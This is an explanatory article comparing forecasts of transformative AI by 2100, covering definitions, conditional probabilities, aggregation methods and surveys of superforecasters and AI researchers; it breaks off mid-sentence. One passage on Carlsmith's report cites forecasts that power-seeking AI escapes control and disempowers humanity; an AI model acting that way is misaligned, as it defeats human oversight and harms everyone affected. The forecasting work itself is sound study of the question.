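# Transformative AI by 2100: what probability different forecasters give, and why they differ

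## What a probability for 2100 refers to

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI researchers, economists, experienced forecasters and others have published estimates of the chance that it arrives by 2100, ranging from about 3% to nearly 100%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about where AI is heading, and partly because the questions cover different events under similar names or attach different conditions to the same event.

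### The events

The term "transformative AI" (TAI) comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined TAI roughly as AI that sets off a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gave a more detailed definition, which is met if any one of three conditions holds. The first is that AI can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second is that AI can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or accounted for more than half of world wages. The third is that an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself drives the transition.

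Karnofsky wanted a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. A system that only read papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could count as TAI if it sped up technological progress enough, and nobody would have to settle whether it was conscious.

Readers often pictured a smaller change than Holden Karnofsky meant by "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy later charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI* found that some writers used the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for changes on the scale of the agricultural revolution. Even if everyone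 agreed on the size of the change, it would be hard to judge whether a forecast had come true. The world economy grew by a larger factor between 1940 and 2020 than between 1760 and 1840, so someone could argue that ordinary software already qualifies.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy analyst who built a model to forecast TAI, defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double in two and a half years instead of about 25, growing roughly 32% a year instead of 2.8%. Tom Davidson, in a report on growth for Open Philanthropy, puts her threshold at 20–30% a year and reserves "explosive growth" for anything above 30%.

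The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) used a lower threshold. Over four months it brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that one question was whether world output, adjusted for inflation, would in any year by 2100 exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak as the baseline means that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The question did not mention AI, so growth from any cause would count, though a survey after the tournament used the same threshold to define TAI. A surveillance state built on AI, which might meet Karnofsky's definition, would qualify only if output also grew that much.

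A forecast about economic growth also can't come true until the effects of AI show up in the statistics. Open Philanthropy's note suggests that AI could "lock in" a transformation before anyone lives through it, just as the results of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less certain by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, separates forecasts of technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. The choice of target can move a date by more than a decade. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can enter a prediction, the crowd forecasting transformative AI put it in 2042. The crowd answering *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) settled on 2055, though the two crowds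 may not be the same people.

AGI has no agreed definition either. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The survey after the XPT defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply as that would. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025, uses a stricter definition. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

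Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about two further events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and for both, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

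Some of these events have an order. Growth of 30% in a year entails growth of 15%. HLMI is harder than AGI as RAND or LEAP define it, because HLMI covers physical work, allows no exceptions and has to undercut human wages. (LEAP's version is more demanding in one respect: somebody must be selling the system.)

The order of HLMI and full automation is unclear. Researchers date full automation about seventy years later than HLMI, but the two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to fill every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, but suspect that some respondents took the question to be about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues similarly describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out.

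Whether TAI or AGI is harder to reach depends on how TAI is defined. Karnofsky considers TAI easier, since AI could transform the world with only a few abilities. When TAI is defined as economic growth above 15%, forecasters consider it much harder than AGI. Superforecasters surveyed after the XPT gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and that rate of growth a 3.8% chance. The 3% at the bottom of the published range is the same group's median for 2100, and it is also a forecast of growth, not of machines matching human workers.

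### Dates and conditions

Forecasters can give a probability for a fixed year, or a year for a fixed probability. A year is usually given as the median arrival date, by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived. The median is only one point on the forecaster's probability curve, so two forecasters with the same median can give very different probabilities for later years.

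Two forecasters with the same median year can give very different probabilities for 2100. Suppose both have a median of 2050. One thinks only engineering and money stand in the way, and gives 95% for 2100. The other thinks present methods will either succeed within a few decades or hit an obstacle nobody knows how to pass, and gives 60%. Someone who gives less than 50% for 2100 has a median after 2100, or possibly none if they think the event may never happen.

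A forecast date that assumes AGI will arrive this century is easily mistaken for an unconditional one, as LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows. The panel forecast whether, before 2100, more than half its members would agree that AGI exists, and if so, in which year. The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall probability of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This is approximate, since the expert with the median probability need not be the expert with the median date. The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading omits the condition and gives 2050 simply as the median forecast.

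A different condition sets aside the possibility that something ruins the world first. Some forecasters give the chance of TAI by 2100 "barring catastrophe", meaning that they ignore futures in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends AI research before TAI arrives. If c is the chance of such a catastrophe, then:

P(TAI by 2100) = (1 − c) × P(TAI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first)

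A conditional forecast of 80% becomes an unconditional forecast of 79% if c, the chance that the condition fails, is 1%, and 72% if c is 10%. The conditional figure can never be lower than the unconditional one. Grace and colleagues used a vaguer condition for HLMI, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and respondents had to decide whether a long depression would count as such a disruption. The question on full automation had no such condition, which is another possible reason for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts.

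Forecasting whether TAI will arrive by 2100 is separate from forecasting the harm it might do. Someone can be nearly sure that it will arrive and think the danger slight, or doubt that it will arrive but expect disaster if it does. The overall risk of catastrophe is the chance that TAI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does, so two people who agree on the chance of arrival can still differ widely on the overall risk.

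### The forecasters

AI researchers are people who publish in the field; Grace and colleagues reached 2,778 of them through the author lists of leading conferences and one journal. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range political and economic questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares their forecasts in the XPT with those of specialists. Economists study what makes output grow, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examines AI's effect on the economy. Staff of AI companies work closest to the newest systems and have a stake in them. Sarma and colleagues count company leaders among those who expect AGI within one to four years. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Part of it prioritizes risks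 from AI, so people tied to it have often thought about these questions for years. Members of the public, who usually have no special knowledge of AI or forecasting, appear in LEAP and in opinion polls.

A domain expert in a survey is someone recruited for their knowledge of the subject, here AI. The groups overlap a good deal. Karnofsky relied on three technical advisers for his 2016 forecast. All three were AI researchers and friends he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell. One was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and would fit three of the descriptions above.

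### From many forecasts to one

Reports seldom print every forecast. They print a single aggregate for the group, and the method of aggregation can shift it by many percentage points. If a hypothetical panel of three people gives TAI by 2100 probabilities of 45%, 80% and 99.5%, the mean (the sum divided by three) is about 75%, while the median (the middle forecast) is 80%.

The third common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The panel's odds are 0.82, 4 and 199. The cube root of their product is about 8.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. The right-hand column below shows the results if the most confident member moves from 99.5% to 99.95%.

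| Method | 45%, 80%, 99.5% | 45%, 80%, 99.95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75% | 75% |
| Median | 80% | 80% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 90% | 95% |

If one of three forecasters moves from 99.5% to 99.95%, the arithmetic mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points, but that forecaster's odds rise from 199 to 1 to 1,999 to 1. The geometric mean of the odds therefore gives great weight to whoever is most certain, in either direction, and a single forecast of 100% would make the panel's combined forecast 100%. To guard against this, some groups drop the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest.

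The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean, using the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the combined probability has to be 5.5%, which is the plain mean. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

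How to combine forecasts also depends on whether the forecasters know the same things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value at the start. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. If they saw the same toss, two thirds is correct, and any average of their forecasts gives that answer. If they saw different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and the correct answer is three quarters, which is higher than either expert's forecast.

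Forecasting researchers handle the second case by extremizing, or pushing the pooled number further from 50%. They multiply the average log odds by a factor γ. A γ of 1 gives the geometric mean of odds, and a γ of 1.5 would raise the invented panel's number from 90% to 96%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites studies in which a γ above 1 improved scores in forecasting tournaments, and shows that the plain geometric mean is exact when the forecasts repeat the same evidence. People who forecast AI to 2100 have mostly seen the same systems and read the same reports, so their case looks closer to the shared toss, which weakens the argument for extremizing their numbers.

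Grace and colleagues take three pairs of a year and a probability from each researcher, fit a smooth curve to them, and average all the curves to get a probability for any year. The published median date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the median of the researchers' own 50% dates. Grace and colleagues count an answer of "never" as a date 100 million years away, which lowers the average probability for every year up to 2100 and beyond. The XPT and LEAP figures are medians of individual answers, which a few "never" responses would barely change. A gap of several percentage points between those panels and the researchers can therefore come from the method of aggregation alone.

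## Superforecasters and AI experts compared

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, mostly on subjects other than AI, while AI experts know the subject but mostly have no such record. The XPT in 2022 and LEAP since 2025 put the same questions about AI to both groups, so their answers give some idea of how much the choice of forecaster matters.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June 2022 to 31 October 2022, closing a month before ChatGPT came out. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Hadshar's summary swaps the two numbers). Some of the experts worked on AI, others on nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts in discussion with teammates, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written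 reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The answers to many of these questions won't be known until 2100, so the organisers scored the long-run questions with reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't confer, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organiser can pay as soon as all the forecasts are in.

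The method assumes that a sensible forecaster's best way to predict the other group's answer is to work out what the evidence supports. She knows little about the people in that group except that they are careful and good at forecasting, so she can expect them to do the same.

A forecaster who is rewarded for matching other forecasters' answers might guess that everyone will be lazy. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if all three answers match. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 0, nobody gains by changing their answer, and the same is true of 100 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same answer,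 only 500 million can win. In practice, organisers try to get the same effect by recruiting forecasters who care about their reputation for rigour.

The paper also gives a more general model. A forecaster submits a number f. The true value is θ and the average of everyone's forecasts is f̄. She dislikes being far from the truth, she loses prize money if she is far from the average, and her effort e costs her C(e):

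U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. If x is the evidence she has gathered, her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

f = (α × E[θ | x] + π × E[f̄ | x]) / (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone's evidence is noisy but unbiased. A forecaster then expects the others to be right on average, so her estimate of the truth matches her prediction of their forecasts, and she reports her honest estimate. A bigger prize also makes her work harder, because better evidence brings her closer to both the truth and the other forecasts.

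Unbiased evidence is a strong assumption for AI in 2100. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by then is 90% likely, but expects a median of 70% from the other group because she considers them too cautious. If she gives equal weight to reporting her own belief and winning the prize for matching their median, she will report 80%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that nobody has much reason to expect bias from people with strong records. That argument is weaker for AI in 2100 because the records come mostly from short-range questions about politics and the economy. Forecasters also have an incentive to ignore information that they think the others lack. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

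In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by having 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned each person to one of three schemes, all with $100 prizes: payment for closeness to the real outcome, payment for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for payment on outcomes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, covering each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than payment on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61). Paying people to predict good forecasters' answers seems to make them about as careful as paying them to predict the outcomes. But an experiment lasting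 less than four weeks can't show whether careful forecasts about 2100 are accurate.

### Forecasts for 2100

One XPT question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Relying on his verdict avoids an argument about the definition of AGI, but one team listed the difficulty of convincing him among the reasons the answer might be no. The XPT also included the question described earlier, on whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year from any cause. The organisers repeated this question in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, this time without prizes or teamwork.

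The table gives each group's median probability for 2100, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (tournament) | 74.8% (27–32) | 85% (12–15) | 87% (5) |
| Growth above 15% in a year (tournament) | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |
| Growth above 15% in a year (follow-up) | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |

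The counts for the Bostrom question are ranges because different numbers of people answered for different years. The tournament figures for growth cover only people who also took the follow-up survey. Among all experts who answered the tournament's growth question, the median was 19%.

Superforecasters gave a 75% probability to Bostrom's verdict that AGI exists, but only about 2.8% to 15% growth. AI experts gave 87% and 25%, so they also thought AGI much likelier than such growth. The choice of event mattered more than the choice of group: the superforecasters' two probabilities differ by 72 percentage points, six times the 12-point gap between the groups on Bostrom's verdict. The groups look further apart on growth if we compare ratios, since the AI experts' probability is about nine times the superforecasters'.

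The AI experts' figures are unreliable because few people answered. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so the median is one person's answer. On rapid growth, the median was 25% among five AI experts in the tournament and 5% among 23 in a follow-up a few months later, only two points above the superforecasters. At least 18 of the 23 were not among the original five, so the drop could mean that the five were unusual or that some of them changed their minds. Experts as a whole gave rapid growth a higher probability than superforecasters did, but how much higher is unclear.

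Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would arrive this century. Asked how likely Nick Bostrom was to say that AGI existed by 2030, superforecasters gave a median of 1% and AI experts 9%. For 2050, the figures were 20.5% and 46%, a gap of about 25 points. The gap for 2100 was half as large.

Hadshar also reports a question on the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could do four things:

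- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most about 100 hours of play.

Superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. The Metaculus crowd expected an easier version of this milestone in 2028 and a harder one in 2040, so on this question the superforecasters expected it later than both the experts and another crowd of forecasters.

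Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the XPT that, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuasion, neither group materially moved the other's views about existential threats. On the Bostrom question, the standard deviation of superforecasters' answers shrank by 42% during the tournament, while that of AI experts' answers tripled. There were five experts, so one person's change of mind could account for the tripling. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from each other or because reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Later work has not removed the disagreement about risk, though the two sides came closer when they considered longer horizons in a sequel that paired worried and sceptical forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on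 AI risk*.

### Inconsistent answers in the follow-up survey

The follow-up survey also asked directly about AGI and TAI by 2070. For AGI, which here meant roughly the cheap replacement of human labour, the superforecasters' median was 13%, against 20% for AI experts and 25% for all experts. These numbers are surprisingly low compared with the tournament's, where a few months earlier superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, twenty years sooner. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because Bostrom might accept as AGI a system that falls well short of replacing all human labour. Hadshar observes more generally that forecasters gave later dates when asked about AGI or TAI directly.

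Other answers are harder to reconcile. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%. In the same survey, about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference. If the same people answered both questions, at least one superforecaster in nine agreed with the statement while giving AGI by 2070 a probability below 50%. The mismatch was larger among experts, of whom 36% gave a probability of at least 50% and 61% agreed with the statement. Respondents may treat "agree" as a weaker commitment than "at least 50%", or may have pictured a less demanding form of AGI when they had no definition in front of them.

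The answers on growth are inconsistent because they give a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, even though an event that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The follow-up survey asked about growth above 15% twice, once under the name "transformative AI" and once without mentioning AI.

| Growth above 15% in a year, follow-up survey | By 2070, labelled "transformative AI" | By 2100, no mention of AI |
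|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

All three groups gave a lower median for the later year. That can't happen if the same people answer both questions and each answers consistently, so some respondents must have contradicted themselves. The superforecasters' median fell by less than one percentage point, which could be little more than rounding. The AI experts' median was three times as high for the earlier year, even though that question allowed thirty fewer years. The most likely cause is the label "transformative AI", which brings to mind a world in which AI has succeeded, whereas a question that mentions only output brings to mind the history of economic growth. Whatever the cause, we can learn little from a difference of a few percentage points between two groups on this question.

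### The arguments the teams wrote down

Hadshar combines the teams' summaries, so they show forecasters' arguments for transformative AI arriving earlier or later, but don't cleanly separate the superforecasters' arguments from the experts'.

People who expected AGI early pointed to recent progress. Language models had begun to write convincing text, image generators had surprised most observers, and DeepMind's Gato had shown that one system could handle many kinds of task. Some teams cited the scaling hypothesis, which holds that more computing power and data will be enough to reach AGI without new theoretical ideas. Others noted that researchers had been hitting milestones sooner than forecasters expected, and that the Metaculus date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. Forecasters also suggested that a war might set off an AI arms race and that quantum computers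 might supply more computing power. One team suggested deferring to those who had studied the question longest, such as Ajeya Cotra and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who both expected AGI relatively soon.

The main reply was that this argument relies too heavily on one or two good years. The idea of AI was about 75 years old, and optimists, including Kurzweil, had been wrong about it for much of that time. One team pointed out that earlier methods had also improved quickly before reaching their limits. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and nobody can tell from that part alone when growth will slow. Several teams doubted that deep learning would reach AGI without at least one more breakthrough, and it is very hard to predict when breakthroughs will happen.

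Other arguments for a later date were more specific. Most human behaviour has never been recorded, so machines have little data from which to learn many ordinary tasks. Building one system that does several things well may be much harder than building a separate system for each. Spending on training couldn't keep growing as fast as it had, and one team cited an estimate that, if the trend continued, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of the largest companies. Governments might restrict AI out of fear, and criminals or hostile states might attack the systems. One team also suggested that we might live in a simulation whose operators would not let us build AGI.

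Few of these arguments give much reason to doubt arrival by 2100. Limits on spending, missing data and the need for a new method all suggest delay, but 2100 was 78 years away when the forecasts were made. One team similarly argued that the answer to the Bostrom question could be yes at some point this century without AI clearing every bottleneck. This helps explain why people who were sceptical about the next few decades could still give high probabilities for the century. In one team, forecasters who stressed the long history of over-optimism gave close to 0% for 2030, 15–40% for 2050 and around 70% for 2100.

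The arguments that bear on 2100 concern events that could stop AI research altogether. Some forecasters put the chance of human extinction at more than 5% over the longest periods, so the far end of their range included "never". Another forecaster gave 55% for 2030 and 100% for both 2050 and 2100. Those 100% forecasts leave no chance of a no, although a teammate wrote in a summary that a catastrophe unrelated to AI was the most likely way for that to happen.

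### The panel of 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% for a year in a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open.

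In the first three waves, in 2025, the two groups mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts tended to expect faster progress. Murphy and colleagues also compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal, so a person's profession is a poor predictor of their forecast. Disagreement between people made up 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty made up the other 49%.

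In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up sets the bar for AGI at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote sets it at beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is much harder to beat, so what the forecasts mean depends on which wording the panel had in mind.

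Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date than the experts on a question about software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Superforecasters expected a model to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and experts by 2030. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but by 2026 their forecasts on both LEAP questions were two or three years earlier than the experts'.

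The gap between superforecasters and experts may have narrowed partly because LEAP and the XPT asked different experts. Many of the XPT's experts specialised in existential risk, and people who choose that field may expect powerful AI sooner than other experts do. LEAP recruited more widely. If its experts are more conservative than the XPT's, the gap would have narrowed even if no superforecaster had changed their mind.

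### Why 75% and 80% are not a trend

The superforecasters' 75% in 2022 and 80% in 2026 refer to different events. The 2022 question was whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, on any grounds he liked, whereas LEAP uses a written standard with a limit on cost. The forecasters also differ. Only about a third of the XPT's superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, after months of teamwork, while LEAP's superforecasters are a different sample answering a monthly survey. These differences could easily account for the five-point gap, so it doesn't show that superforecasters became more confident.

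A third set of forecasts falls between the two. In 2022 and 2023, Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, asked superforecasters to assess *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and added questions about AGI. In May 2023, their median probability of AGI was 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The LEAP figure in the table is an overall probability converted from the conditional median year of 2047.

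| When | Event | Before 2100 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, XPT | Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% by 2050 | 74.8% |
| Winter 2022–23, XPT follow-up | AI cheaply replaces human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 | no question |
| May 2023, Good Judgment | AGI exists | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 | 60% |
| Spring 2026, LEAP | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | about 40% by 2047 | 80% |

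The forecasts for 2100 fall and then rise again. The forecasts for earlier dates look more like a real shift, since the 2023 group didn't reach a 40% probability until 2070 and the 2026 group reached it by 2047. But the wording and the groups' membership also changed, so it is impossible to say how much of that 23-year difference reflects a change of opinion.

The superforecasters' probabilities also depended heavily on which event they were forecasting. They gave 80% to the first of the six premises in Carlsmith's report, which is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand their own strategic position and outperform people at tasks which bring real power. Carlsmith gave this premise 65%. In the same exercise, the superforecasters gave 40% to AGI by 2070.

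Before they could discuss the first premise, 21 superforecasters gave it probabilities from 5% to 91.5%. The median was 75% among the ten who were also AI experts and 60% among the other eleven. That difference is small compared with the range within each group; the AI experts' estimates, for example, ranged from 9% to 91.5%.

The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises would hold, ending in an existential catastrophe by 2070, while Carlsmith had given 5%. They were more confident than he was that the technology would arrive, but much less confident that it would escape control and disempower humanity.

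### The same people asked twice

A question that LEAP asked its panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 gives better evidence of changing opinion. Panelists judged how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

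Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average level that each group expected:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered the same question in both years, so this movement reflects a change in their views. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the groups roughly halved, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome. In 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", with 43% choosing it. The share of experts who chose it rose from 38% to 53%.

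However, about three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The many changes in opposite directions suggest that some participants would give a different number on a different day, and that answers also drifted modestly upward overall.

Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, and Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution as an example, so it roughly matches the size of change that defines TAI. In spring 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach Level 9 or higher by 2040, up from 32% in the first wave, and superforecasters gave about 32%. That is about eight times the 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070 that the XPT's superforecasters gave when TAI was defined as growth above 15%. Opinion has moved since then, but answers to the repeated question have changed far less than that. Much of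 the difference probably arises because forecasters judged AI by its place in history in the newer survey and by a single year's output in the XPT.

The two groups were also close together in later waves. In the ninth, from May to June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the XPT, the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about threats to humanity as a whole, so the reversal may not extend to catastrophes on that scale. Neither set of forecasts shows which group is right, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on short-run questions in the XPT had no correlation with beliefs about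 existential risk.

In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the panel forecast economic growth again, this time assuming that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The XPT's threshold was higher, at 15%, and applied to growth in the whole world economy.

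## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Some of the XPT's questions got answers from only five AI experts. Surveys of published AI researchers are far larger, and their organisers can randomly assign differently worded questions to respondents. These surveys therefore give the best evidence of how much a forecast for 2100 depends on how the question is worded.

### Surveys up to 2022

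Early surveys mostly polled whoever attended a conference. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, 123 people said when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years".

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint those results beside their own survey from 2012 and 2013, whose findings were very different. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and asked for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than later surveys set for the same term.

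| Group | Replies | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 |

The median year for a 90% chance comes before 2100 in every group. However, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for 90%, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians. Counting them as infinitely late would push the overall median past 2075. The overall median year for a 50% chance, 2040, also depends heavily on people from the AGI conferences, who had already committed themselves to building general AI. They supplied 42% of the replies, and their own median was also 2040. The medians for the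 other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published researchers instead of conference audiences. Its first survey, conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied gave HLMI, now defined more strictly, a 50% chance by 2061. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers from the same conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but asked about machines that could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. Their 50% date was 2059, according to a table of past surveys kept by AI Impacts. The group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that the different definition makes this result hard to compare with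 the others. The 2022 survey used the 2016 wording again and got a 50% date of 2060, one year earlier than in 2016.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues repeated the survey on a larger scale. They collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

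Half the respondents gave dates for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. Either way, Grace and colleagues had three points from each person. The smooth curve they fitted to them was a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Its shape k and scale θ are the two numbers they could adjust. For a researcher who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years ahead, they chose the k and θ that make this sum smallest:

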